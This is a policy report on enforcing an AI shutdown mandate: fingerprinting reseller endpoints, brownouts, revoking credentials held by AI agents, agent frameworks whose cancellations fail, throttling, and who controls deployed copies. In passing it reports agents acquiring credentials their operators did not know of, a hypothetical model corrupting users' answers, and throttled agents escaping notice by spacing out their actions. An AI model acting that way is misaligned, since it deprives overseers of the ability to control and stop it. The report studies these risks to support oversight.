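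| Method | Queries | Genuine model rejected | Substitute accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap fingerprinting | 100 to each endpoint | 3% | 5% |
| Statistical comparison | A separate set of 600 | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| One-word questions, full set | 40 groups of questions | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| One-word questions, short set | About 100 | Under 11% | Under 11% |

The two rates for one-word questions are equal because the researchers set the threshold where both errors were equally common. Statistical comparison accepted more substitutes because it can fail when two models give similar answers, as neighbouring versions often do. One-word questions were also much worse at identifying a model's family, with an accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 18.4% for guessing.

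Before setting up these six endpoints, Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three of the resellers. Eleven failed the fingerprint check, and another three matched the right model but gave answers unusually far from the official ones. Two resellers' "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In the one-word tests, a company's flagship endpoint was similarly indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. If these matches are correct, an order against GPT-5 would miss the customers of those two resellers, and an order against an open-weight model could cut off people who think they are paying for a different model.

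A fingerprint match does not prove that two services are the same. All three resellers' endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check, but they scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, while Google's own service scored 84%. The check did not identify what was different about the resellers' service.

False matches become a serious problem when few endpoints run the prohibited model. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 unlabelled endpoints, of which 20 run the model, and LLMmap's error rates stay the same. The regulator would identify about 19 of the 20, but also wrongly match about 49 of the other 980. Only 28% of the matched endpoints would run the prohibited model. Such a match could justify asking an operator for its records, but not cutting it off.

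A provider could also defeat the test by recognising the questions and sending only those to the model it advertises, or by changing models the next day. Some products don't let an investigator ask arbitrary questions. If the letter program accepts only complaints, the investigator may have to work from ordinary letters, a method *Say Shibboleth* calls passive fingerprinting. Regulators could also use fingerprinting after an order to look for copies that are still running.

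### Short cut-offs before the permanent one

Advance notice doesn't reach everyone who depends on a model. Kim estimates that 82% of switches away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Some of the applications that switched late were probably no longer in use, but reviewers classed 40% of the late switches as repairs to a working product.

A brownout is a short planned cut-off that exposes dependencies while the provider can still restore service. GitHub's *Deprecating password authentication* (2020) says the aim is to trigger alerts that help customers find the calls they still need to change. GitHub scheduled two three-hour brownouts on 30 September 2020 and two more on 28 October, before it permanently stopped accepting passwords for its programming interface on 13 November. GitHub (2026) announced a similar plan for an AI service, GitHub Models, with brownouts on 16 and 23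 July 2026 and full retirement on 30 July.

In 2026, Atlassian used a much longer series of temporary cut-offs to retire an old type of password that programs used to reach Bitbucket, its code-storage service. Atlassian's *Deprecation notice* scheduled four a day from 9 June. Each lasted 15 minutes in the first week and five hours by the last week of July, and the permanent cut-off followed on 28 July.

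In comments under the notice, one customer said it had replaced its passwords after a failure on 9 June and thought the problem was solved, until another failure on 18 June. It had probably overlooked a program. Another customer asked Atlassian for a list of users who still had the old passwords. A third was affected on 9 June but noticed nothing during several later brownouts, and asked whether they were still happening.

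Atlassian's timetable had a weakness because every cut-off began at midnight, 6 am, noon or 6 pm UTC. A nightly job at 3:30 would have worked normally until 14 July, when the cut-offs first lasted four hours. A nightly job at 5:30 would not have failed until after the permanent cut-off. Varying the start times would probably have exposed both jobs earlier.

Programs can also fail without alerting their users. Kim's reviewers found hidden failures in 8% of the genuine moves. In one case, an application that had lost its model identified every dog as a golden retriever. People could miss such failures during a brownout.

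Brownouts are useful for a shutdown mandate mainly because their effects cross company boundaries. If the developer closes an endpoint for 15 minutes, the insurer's letter program fails, even though the developer has never heard of the insurer. The developer learns of the failure only if the insurer tells the vendor and the vendor tells the developer, so a mandate that used brownouts would need to require these reports. It would also have to protect hospitals and other critical users from the test.

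An emergency order leaves no time for a series of brownouts, so developers would have to run them in advance. Google already does this with Chubby, an internal service that helps other programs coordinate. Chubby was so reliable that engineers built programs that couldn't work without it, which Google's *Service Level Objectives* calls over-reliance. If Chubby has had too few real failures in a quarter, Google takes it down deliberately.

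### Estimating how many dependencies are still missing

Comparing two incomplete searches can give an estimate of how many dependencies both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies it to two lists of deaths.

Suppose a company's network logs reveal 120 services that use a model and a code search reveals 90, with 72 services on both lists. The logs therefore found 72 of the 90 services in the code search, or 80%. If they also found 80% of all the services, the total is 120 / 0.8, or 150. The general formula multiplies the sizes of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

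*N* = 120 × 90 / 72 = 150

Together the lists contain 120 + 90 − 72 = 138 different services, so about 12 are still missing.

The estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same services. Suppose the true total is 200, so the 120 services in the logs are 60% of it. If the two searches were independent, about 60% of the 90 services in the code search, or 54, would also be in the logs. The formula would then correctly give 120 × 90 / 54 = 200.

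But busy, approved services are more likely both to appear in the traffic and to have code in the company's main archive. This could raise the overlap from 54 to 72 and lower the estimate to 150. The company would believe it had missed 12 services when it had missed 62. The usual margin of error, about 10 services in either direction, would be too small to reveal the mistake.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors whose diagnoses go into one database often report the same cases to the others. It recommends using at least three sources, because with only two, nobody can check whether they are independent.

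Poor matching causes the opposite error. A service may appear in the traffic logs under a machine's address and in the code under a project name. If the company fails to match 12 of the 72 services that appear in both, the overlap falls to 60 and the estimate rises to 180.

A brownout is a good third source because it reveals services when they fail, even if they don't appear in the logs or the code archive. Suppose a brownout disrupts 20 services, and only 14 of them are among the 138 already known. The company then appears to have found about 70% of its services, which would mean there are about 197 in total and nearly 60 still missing.

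## How are credentials and AI agents cut off?

A developer that ends all inference doesn't need to revoke users' credentials, because no model is running to answer their requests. Revocation matters when an order bars only some users, as the June directive did on paper. It also matters when the danger comes from an AI agent, whose credentials for other systems stay valid after its model stops.

### How services check credentials

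The letter vendor's credential is an API key, which stops working once the developer deletes it from its records.

Many other services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without the password. When the insurer connects an agent to its mail system this way, a login service issues two tokens. The agent's software sends the access token with each request and uses the refresh token only to get a new access token when the old one expires. According to Microsoft, access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes, while refresh tokens can last 14 days or more.

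| Credential | How a service checks it | How to revoke it | What may still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Looks it up in the issuer's records | Delete or disable the key | Servers using an old copy of the records |
| Access token | Verifies its signature and expiry time, or queries the issuer | Notify each service that accepts it, or wait for it to expire | The token itself, at any service that misses the notice |
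| Refresh token | The login service looks it up at each renewal | Cancel it at the login service | Access tokens already issued |
| Service account (an account for a program) | Checks the keys or tokens issued to the account | Disable the account | Tokens already issued, and jobs handed to other systems |
| Certificate (a signed file that identifies a program) | Verifies its signature and expiry date, and sometimes consults a list of revoked certificates | Add it to the list | Services that don't consult the list |
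| Delegated permission | Looks up the user's consent, or reads it from a token | Withdraw the consent | Tokens already passed to other agents |

Cancelling a refresh token prevents renewal but may leave existing access tokens valid. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires login services that follow the standard to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens.

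### Why a closed account can still work

Many access tokens carry a digital signature from the login service. The mail system can verify the signature and read the expiry time without contacting the login service. This makes the check fast, but the mail system doesn't detect when a token has been revoked.

Suppose the login service issues a 60-minute token at 11:59 and the insurer closes the agent's account at 12:00. The mail system would still accept the token until 12:59. A five-minute token would stop working at 12:04. Microsoft says Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, may take up to an hour to detect a deleted account if it has to wait for a token to expire.

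Shorter token lifetimes put more load on the login service. If 36,000 agents renew their tokens once an hour, the service handles 10 renewals a second, compared with 120 if the tokens last five minutes. An outage also cuts off more agents. If the login service fails for 10 minutes, about a sixth of the 60-minute tokens expire before it recovers, and 6,000 agents lose access. With five-minute tokens, all 36,000 lose access. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

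The mail system could instead check each token with the login service as it arrives. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes a standard way to do this and warns that storing the answers reduces the load but makes them less current. If the mail system reuses an answer for five minutes, it can accept a revoked token for up to five minutes. Without stored answers, every request depends on the login service. In Authrim's *Token Introspection Load Test*, 95% of requests finished within about 0.3 seconds at 300 requests a second, and within 2.6 seconds at about 735 a second. This was one software project's test of its own product, so a large provider's figures could be very different.

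### Sending notices to services

A login service can also notify other services when it revokes access. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, approved three final specifications for such notices. The Shared Signals Framework delivers the notices, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions, and the third specification covers changes to account security (Help Net Security, *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*). The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2025) includes a "session revoked" notice, which a mail system, for example, can use to refuse a token that hasn't expired. The profile applies to "human or robotic users", so it can cover AI agents.

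Microsoft has offered its own version since 2022, and testing suggests that coverage is a bigger problem than speed. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the German security company ERNW, examined tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found that only 33 supported the notices. Azure's storage and key-management services did not. ERNW timed revocations at four services. Most took 10 to 40 seconds in SharePoint and Teams, but those in Exchange, the mail service, often took up to five minutes. ERNW made only three measurements of each kind, but the results are within the 15 minutes that Microsoft says a notice may take.

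Coverage is growing. Microsoft added its Power Platform in August 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). The notices cover much less for programs that sign in under their own accounts, as many agents do. For these programs, Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* says the notices apply only to requests sent through Microsoft Graph, an interface to mail, files and other data. They don't cover "managed identities", accounts whose credentials Microsoft's cloud handles automatically.

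Microsoft lets some tokens last up to 28 hours because notices can end their access early. It argues that this makes applications more stable without weakening security. But if a notice failed to arrive, a token could keep working for the full 28 hours. A mandate to end access within 15 minutes would therefore have to cap token lifetimes at 15 minutes for any service without reliable notices.

### Stopping the model and stopping the agent

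Suppose the insurer's agent pays claims as well as writing letters. At noon the developer shuts down its model, and nobody does anything else.

| What the agent was doing or had set up | What happens after noon |
|---|---|
| Letters it was drafting | Drafting stops, because it needs the model |
| Ten payments that the bank will release at 6 pm | The bank pays them |
| A nightly job that copies claim files to cloud storage | It runs every night until somebody deletes it |
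| A second agent that uses another developer's model | It continues with the credentials it received |
| Access to the mail account | Any program that has the credentials can still use it |

Revoking the agent's mail and bank credentials takes away its tools while the model keeps serving everyone else. When only one agent is misbehaving, this is far less disruptive than shutting down the model. But the model's developer usually can't do it, because the insurer, its bank and its mail provider control those credentials. The insurer's list of credentials may also be incomplete, since Colgan and colleagues note that agents have acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

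The stop command in the agent's own software may not stop everything either. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In each, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run cancelled. This often happened when the action ran on a separate thread, a part of the program that the framework couldn't interrupt. Three of the frameworks cancelled the same action cleanly when Khan wrote it in an interruptible form.

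Time limits were just as inconsistent. OpenAI's framework did not allow a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt. CrewAI let the action finish after the deadline and then reported a timeout. Khan's test programs used no AI model and only wrote entries to a log, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often. Khan also found 13 public incidents involving failed cancellations or repeated actions.

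An operator can avoid some of these problems by never giving the agent reusable credentials. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials, checks each request against the agent's permissions and carries out the operation itself. The insurer could then cut off the agent in one place. Khan built a similar gate that blocked every failure in the tests and added about a millisecond to each action. These designs work only if every action passes through the intermediary, and a fault there could stop all of a company's agents at once.

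### A sound order of operations

If the insurer revokes an access token but leaves the refresh token valid, the agent's software will simply get a new one. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, therefore begin their shutdown procedure by preventing the creation of new authority. For the insurer, a simpler version would have five steps:

1. Stop new credentials. The insurer disables the agent's account at the login service and removes its right to create keys, accounts or other agents.
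2. Revoke existing credentials. These include refresh tokens, API keys, certificates and any tokens the agent passed on.
3. End sessions and queued work. The insurer closes open connections, because some services check a credential only when a connection starts. It also deletes scheduled jobs and asks the bank to hold the ten payments.
4. Block the route. A firewall rule stops traffic from the agent's machines to the bank and mail system, including requests that use credentials missing from the insurer's list.
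5. Test that the old credentials fail. The insurer sends a harmless request with each one, from more than one location, and repeats the test after the longest token lifetime has passed.

If the agent is already causing damage, the insurer may need to block its network route first, since a firewall rule can take effect in seconds and doesn't require a list of credentials. But the block won't stop the bank from releasing payments it has already accepted, and it could prevent the insurer's own cancellation commands from reaching jobs on the blocked machines. The insurer still has to revoke the credentials, because they might work from somewhere else.

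The tests in the last step are necessary because a confirmation message doesn't guarantee that a token was revoked. Under the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, a login service returns the same success code whether it has revoked a valid token or received an invalid one. An administrator who submits the wrong string would see a success message while the real token still worked.

#### Work that services have already accepted

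Zhu and Wang describe a case in which all the usual signs of a successful stop are misleading. The controller receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the original token and sees that the agent's process has exited. But a queue at another company has already accepted a message from the agent, and a program there then completes the task.

The proposed solution is a "fence" at each service that, once in place, rejects any new action relying on withdrawn authority, even if the job was already waiting. In tests, a scheduled action went through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that withdrew the authority without a fence. The action failed in both runs that combined withdrawal with a fence. No outside service took part, so banks and mail providers would still have to build such fences, and payments they had already accepted would still stand.

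The procedure has three possible results: all work under the old authority has ended, some is still active, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. If a service doesn't respond in time, the result is recorded as "indeterminate" and never as success. A shutdown mandate could adopt the same rule for company reports, because a firm under pressure to comply might otherwise treat a supplier's silence as confirmation that work has ended.

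Revocation can also remove too much. Suppose one document-reading agent works for both the claims department and the fraud team, and the insurer withdraws only the claims department's permission. Deleting the agent would interrupt the fraud team's work. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking a single link in the chain of permissions and leaving an agent active if it has another valid grant. Zhu and Wang add that the service must explicitly move any continuing work to the remaining grant. Otherwise the agent could finish the claims department's jobs on the fraud team's authority.

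### Identifying agents and recording who authorised them

An agent that uses a claims handler's login is hard to cut off without cutting off the handler too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent using it. The insurer could then block the agent while the handler kept working, and investigators could see from the logs which of the two had acted.

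South distinguishes between revoking an agent's credentials and removing its identity. An agent whose credentials have been revoked may still have a registered account and trusted connections to other services, which could let it return. Companies already use a standard called SCIM to create and delete employees' accounts across many services. An experimental extension would do the same for agents, so deleting an agent from the company's central directory would remove it from every connected service.

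There are several competing identity systems. SPIFFE gives programs short-lived identities that renew automatically, but it depends on one organisation controlling the infrastructure, so it is less useful when the insurer's agent deals with a bank. Microsoft and Okta sell their own agent identity systems, but South warns that these work together only to a limited extent. An agent that operates across several companies could end up with several identities, and somebody would have to find and remove each one.

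#### Chains of delegation

When an agent passes work to a second agent, it may also pass on part of its authority. Some tokens let their holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer, so the issuer has no record of who received the copy. South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved". A partial remedy is to limit the number of uses, so that a token allowing 20 payments can't be used for more, even if the issuer revokes it late.

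*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes another option, in which each token refers to the one it came from. A service checks every token in the chain, so revoking one also disables all the tokens derived from it. The check takes longer as the chain grows. If checking each token takes 50 milliseconds, a chain of six adds 0.3 seconds to every request.

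*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch" that would invalidate every credential derived from a revoked authority, including those of sub-agents. It argues that legal revocation doesn't depend wholly on the agent's cooperation. Revocation could clarify who is liable for what the agent does afterward, but a mail system that checks only the signature would still accept the revoked credential.

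Technical proposals have multiplied in 2026. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites Internet-Drafts on agent certificates, agent identity, delegated authorisation and receipts that record each delegation. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that would revoke all of a user's tokens at a service. This would make the second step of the insurer's procedure much quicker. However, anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and these drafts are not yet standards.

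The US government is at an early stage too. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on questions including how to identify an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of them and is still inviting comments. The proposed project would start with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which would be harder for the insurer to identify and cut off.

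#### Credentials that nobody manages

These identity systems don't help with accounts that a company has forgotten. Microsoft's *Implement security for workload identities* says that accounts for programs "often have no formal lifecycle process", so nobody may be responsible for closing them when a project ends. GitGuardian's counts of leaked keys roughly indicate how many credentials end up in public code, but not how many a typical organisation holds or can account for.

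A shutdown mandate could require companies to count their machine credentials and check how many have a known owner and purpose. If a company had 1,000 credentials and knew the owner and purpose of only 850, in an emergency it would have to either revoke the other 150 without knowing what would fail or leave them active without knowing who was using them.

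## How does throttling work, and when does it reduce harm?

Throttling leaves the model running within limits, whereas revoking a credential ends its holder's access. Much of the thinking about such intermediate measures goes back to the 2023 paper *Deployment corrections*. The AI Kill Switch Act borrows the paper's vocabulary in the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework".

### From a 2023 paper to current practice

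O'Brien and colleagues sort the measures into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on frequency of use, restrictions on capabilities, restrictions on uses, and shutdown. Much of the list comes from an earlier paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues add a four-stage process of preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, adapted from US guidance on computer security incidents.

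Their invented incident with the hourly prompt limit shows how the stages fit together. When the company first raises the limit, AI agents that used to stall several minutes into each hour become practical, and some of them run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company already has a plan for this kind of misuse and a list of exempt customers. Its security team learns of the campaign by monitoring news reports, and restores the limit. Over several months of recovery, the company identifies the culprits and adds tracking, then lifts the limit.

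Preparation is the hardest stage to improvise during an incident. In another of the incidents, the model misbehaves at night while the chief executive is asleep, and the head of the security team can shut it down because the plan gives them that authority. O'Brien and colleagues also want customer contracts to allow such restrictions, so that a promise of uninterrupted service doesn't push a company to restore a dangerous model.

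Companies have adopted parts of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's safety policy, which provides for reducing access after misuse, returning to an earlier version of a model and holding regular drills. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to real incidents and includes a category for withdrawn or disabled systems and features. Its examples include halting a product in one country and limiting it to lower-risk sectors. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 mechanisms for governing inference rely on technology already in commercial use. The tools exist, but there is much less evidence that companies have set the thresholds and drawn up the customer lists that O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

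### Limits on requests and text

The simplest way to throttle a model is to limit how often customers can call it. Anthropic's *Rate limits* separately caps each customer organisation's requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. (Tokens here are words or parts of words, not account access tokens.) On the highest standard tier, an organisation can send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 13,000 requests and receive up to 2 million output tokens per minute.

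Anthropic enforces the limits with a method called a token bucket, in which "tokens" has yet another meaning and stands for permits. The bucket holds at most *B* permits. Each request uses one, and the software adds *r* new permits a second until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, the request fails. The most requests that can pass in *t* seconds is therefore

*B* + *rt*.

With a capacity of 100 and a refill rate of 10 a second, at most 100 + 10 × 60 = 700 requests pass in a minute. A customer who has been idle can send up to 110 in the first second, although the long-term rate is only 10 a second. Over an hour the maximum is 36,100, so the initial burst adds little to the total.

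Each account has its own bucket, so a user with 50 accounts could send 35,000 requests a minute. Ansari lists this tactic, spreading queries over many false identities, among the threats from users. Identity checks make it harder, but a reseller's credential can still combine traffic from many people the developer doesn't know.

### Less computing power

A developer can also assign fewer servers to a model. This caps total output no matter how many accounts people open, but it slows hospitals as much as spammers unless the developer first separates their requests.

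Future chips might offer finer control. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulated an NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre chip, and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting a resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%, but the effect depended on whether the chip was reading the prompt or writing the answer. Delaying responses from one of the chip's caches slowed the writing by 80% and hardly affected the reading. Shrinking the same cache mainly slowed the reading.

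After a change, the simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond at typical speeds. The controls would have no software interface, so a model with full access to its host computer couldn't turn them off. But they would have to be built into new chips, so a shutdown order issued today could not rely on them.

### Limits by user group and region

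In January 2026 the social network X placed several kinds of limit on its chatbot Grok in quick succession. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok's public account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine. They estimate that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. On 8 January X restricted image creation to paying users, which significantly reduced the number of images.

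The next week, X stopped all users of the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and blocked users from generating such images where they were illegal, according to DW. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X had throttled only the most visible route to the model, and Grok's separate app and website kept generating sexual content in private.

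A company can also start with a small group of users and add more. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to let thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams use more permissive models for cyber defense after passing identity checks.

The end-user labels in OpenAI's programming interface also affect who loses access when OpenAI suspends suspicious users. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer's traffic can trigger a temporary loss of access to certain models while OpenAI reviews it. If the customer labels each end user, OpenAI can suspend only the suspicious one, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. The page refers to a period of seven days, so one client could cause a letter-writing program to go offline for a week.

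### Disabled capabilities and weaker models

Some restrictions limit what the model can do rather than how fast it runs. Besides filters and limits on tools, O'Brien and colleagues list reducing the amount of text a model can consider at once and resetting a session after a fixed number of prompts. Both make long tasks harder without affecting short questions much.

Developers now often send a risky request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to GPT-5.2, which is less skilled at hacking. Anthropic takes the same approach to biology with its Fable models. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that flagged biology requests go to Opus 5.

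The classifiers behind these switches can affect many legitimate users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and did not want to delay the model's release for other subjects. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design still went to Opus 5.

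The switch is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but software companies that call the model through the API have to set it up themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a success code with a note that the model stopped. The checks cover all of the model's input, including attached files. If the insurer's letter program ran on Fable, a toxicology report attached to a complaint could trigger a block, and a program that checked only the success code might produce an empty letter.

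### Queues and automatic retries

Reducing a model's capacity can have almost no effect on users or a very large one, depending on how busy the model is. The simplest model of a queue assumes that requests arrive at random, that the system handles them one at a time, and that handling times vary randomly around an average. If λ requests arrive each second and the system can handle μ, the average time a request spends in the system is

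1 / (μ − λ) seconds, as long as μ is greater than λ.

Suppose 80 requests arrive each second.

| Capacity per second | Average time in the system | Backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 seconds | Stable |
| 85 | 0.2 seconds | Stable |
| 70 | Keeps rising | Grows by 10 requests a second |

Suppose a system can handle 100 requests per second and receives 80. Cutting its capacity by 15% makes the average response time four times as long. If capacity is cut by 30%, the system can't keep up, and after ten minutes 6,000 requests are waiting and a new one waits about 86 seconds. Restoring capacity to 100 requests per second would then clear the backlog in five minutes, but restoring it only to 85 would take 20. These times are only illustrative, because real AI servers handle many requests at once and take longer over each. But any system builds up a backlog if requests keep arriving faster than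 it can handle them.

The developer can avoid a backlog by rejecting the excess requests, but most programs automatically try again. Suppose 80 new requests arrive each second, the endpoint accepts 70, and programs retry each rejected request every second until it is accepted. In the next second 90 requests arrive and 20 are rejected. After a minute 680 arrive each second, of which 600 are retries. Rejecting requests also uses some of the endpoint's capacity, so retries can reduce the number it accepts.

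The usual remedy is exponential backoff. A program waits one second before its first retry, then two, four and eight, with a random variation so that thousands of programs don't all retry at once. Google saw the need for this in June 2025, when a fault crashed Service Control, which checks requests to Google's cloud services. Engineers disabled the faulty code within 40 minutes, and most regions recovered within two hours. Cybersecurity News reports that in one large region, however, the restarting tasks all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it, so Google had to throttle the restart. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) quotes Google's acknowledgement that Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff.

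A model's developer could face the same problem when it lifts a limit, so it should raise capacity in steps. Clear error messages also help. Anthropic usually tells customers who exceed an ordinary rate limit how many seconds to wait. The error for reaching a monthly spending cap doesn't give the wait in seconds, and automatic retries fail until access resumes. A limit imposed by a government order should have its own error code, so that programs switch to a fallback instead of retrying for days.

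### Priority classes

Backoff spreads requests out but doesn't add capacity. If 80 new requests arrive each second and the model can handle 70, some users will have to wait or go without a response.

Suppose 10 of the 80 requests per second come from hospitals and emergency services. If the model always handles these first, interrupting other work when necessary, they take an average of 1 / (70 − 10), or about 0.02 seconds. The whole backlog falls on the other customers. Without priority, hospitals and emergency services would face the same 86-second wait as everyone else after ten minutes of throttling.

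The developer has to set up these priority classes before an emergency because it can't tell when a request sent with a vendor's credential comes from a hospital. Anthropic lets a customer divide its account into workspaces with separate limits. A vendor could put its safety-critical clients in one workspace and ask the developer in advance to exempt that workspace from any throttling. If companies could declare themselves critical during the emergency, too many would do so. If 75 of the 80 requests were in the priority class, a capacity of 70 wouldn't be enough to serve them all.

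Exemptions also create risks. In one hypothetical incident from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers keeping access for approved customers but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts. In another, the model itself interferes with users' requests, and exempted customers keep receiving wrong answers to about 15% of their requests. A priority class is therefore suited to incidents in which outsiders misuse the model. If the model is the source of the danger, critical customers need to move to another system.

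### Which harms does throttling reduce?

Throttling works best against harms that grow with the number of outputs, such as spam, fake reviews and the sexualised images of women that Grok posted on X. Grok was posting about 200,000 of these images a day. A 90% cut in volume, with the same mix of requests, would have prevented 180,000 of them but still allowed 20,000 a day, so X's later restriction on the content itself was a better remedy, even with its gaps.

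A rate limit reduces harm much less when a single answer is enough to cause it. Suppose somebody wants instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, and each attempt to get past the safeguards has a 1% chance of success. With 700 attempts a day, success on the first day is almost certain (1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%). Cutting the limit to 70 attempts a day lowers that chance to about 51%, but the attacker still reaches 700 attempts after ten days. The limit only delays the attacker, which is useful if the developer finds the account or repairs the safeguard during those ten days.

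Throttling is more useful against AI agents because they need many calls to the model to finish a task. An agent that needs 5,000 calls to move through a company's network takes five hours at 1,000 calls an hour and 50 hours at 100. Ma and Forzani similarly argue that slowing hardware forces the operator either to accept slower work, which gives investigators time, or to switch to a weaker model. But OpenAI needed four days to trace July's intrusion to its own agents, so even 50 hours may not be enough. O'Brien and colleagues warn that patient attackers can space out their actions so that monitoring systems don't connect them. A throttled agent might escape notice in the same way unless the monitoring covers longer periods.

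Users may also take their requests elsewhere. If a throttle blocks 90% of requests and 80% of those go to an equally capable model, total harm falls by only 18%. Throttling Fable 5 in June would probably have done little about the flaws described in the Amazon report, since other companies' models could find them too. Grok was harder to replace because its images appeared instantly on a large social network. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

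Even where a general limit works, it blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Cutting all traffic by 90% stops 900 harmful requests and 899,100 harmless ones. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others also stops 900, but blocks only about 10,000 harmless ones. General throttling makes most sense in the first hours of an incident, when nobody yet knows which requests are harmful. Once the developer can recognise those requests, it should replace the general limit with a narrower one.

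### How could an order state a limit?

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives does not specify a unit for throttling. The unit matters because a company could obey a badly worded order without reducing the model's output much.

Output tokens are the best general measure to cap, since they reflect what the model produces and developers already record them. A cap on requests allows customers to put more work into each one. A cap on input tokens is also unreliable. Anthropic doesn't count text that the model has recently processed and stored, so a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can send 10 million if 80% of them are already stored. A cap on chips becomes looser whenever engineers find a way to produce more text with the same chips.

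An order also has to limit total usage, not just each customer's allowance. Anthropic's published limits are maximums, and many customers presumably use far less. Halving a limit of 2 million tokens would not affect a customer who uses 500,000. A percentage cut needs a baseline too, because half of Monday's peak may be more than all of Sunday night's traffic.

A workable order might read as follows:

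> From 18:00 UTC today, the developer may generate no more than 50 million output tokens with version 5.1 in any five-minute period. This total covers all endpoints, cloud platforms and internal uses. The developer must reserve 5 million of these tokens for the accounts in the annex. The order expires after 72 hours unless the agency renews it.

The developer could implement this limit as a token bucket. A bucket with a capacity of 5 million tokens and a refill rate of 150,000 a second lets through at most 5 million + 150,000 × 300 = 50 million tokens in five minutes. A larger bucket with the same refill rate would violate the order during a burst, even if the average stayed below the limit. The developer would also have to divide the total among its cloud partners, since each may count only its own traffic. Both that division and the accounts in the annex need to be in place beforehand.

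A limit on capabilities can't be defined as a number of tokens. An order to disable help with hacking could instead require the model to refuse at least 99% of an agreed set of test requests, or send them to a weaker model. The order should also cap the share of harmless requests that the developer may block. Without that cap, a filter would comply even if it blocked almost an entire subject, as Fable 5's first biology filter did.

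## Who can stop a model that its developer does not control?

An order to throttle or stop a model works only on the copies that its recipient controls, and some customers run their own copies. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has told a federal appeals court it can't see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes an earlier court statement that company staff can't log in to a military system to change or disable the models. Even an update needs approval from the government and its cloud provider, AWS.

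Anthropic was answering a suggestion that it might sabotage military operations, so it had a reason to stress how little control it has. Its account is still plausible, because few customers with classified data would give a supplier remote access. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that, in the wider dispute, a split panel let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain and that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

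### Who has technical control in each case

| Case | Who can still stop the model | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Private deployment under licence | The customer, and whoever runs its servers | Withhold updates, end the licence or sue |
| Version modified by another company | Whoever holds the modified weights, and their host | Stop it only if it runs on the developer's servers |
| Stolen weights | The thief, and any company that rents the thief computers | Help investigators recognise the model |
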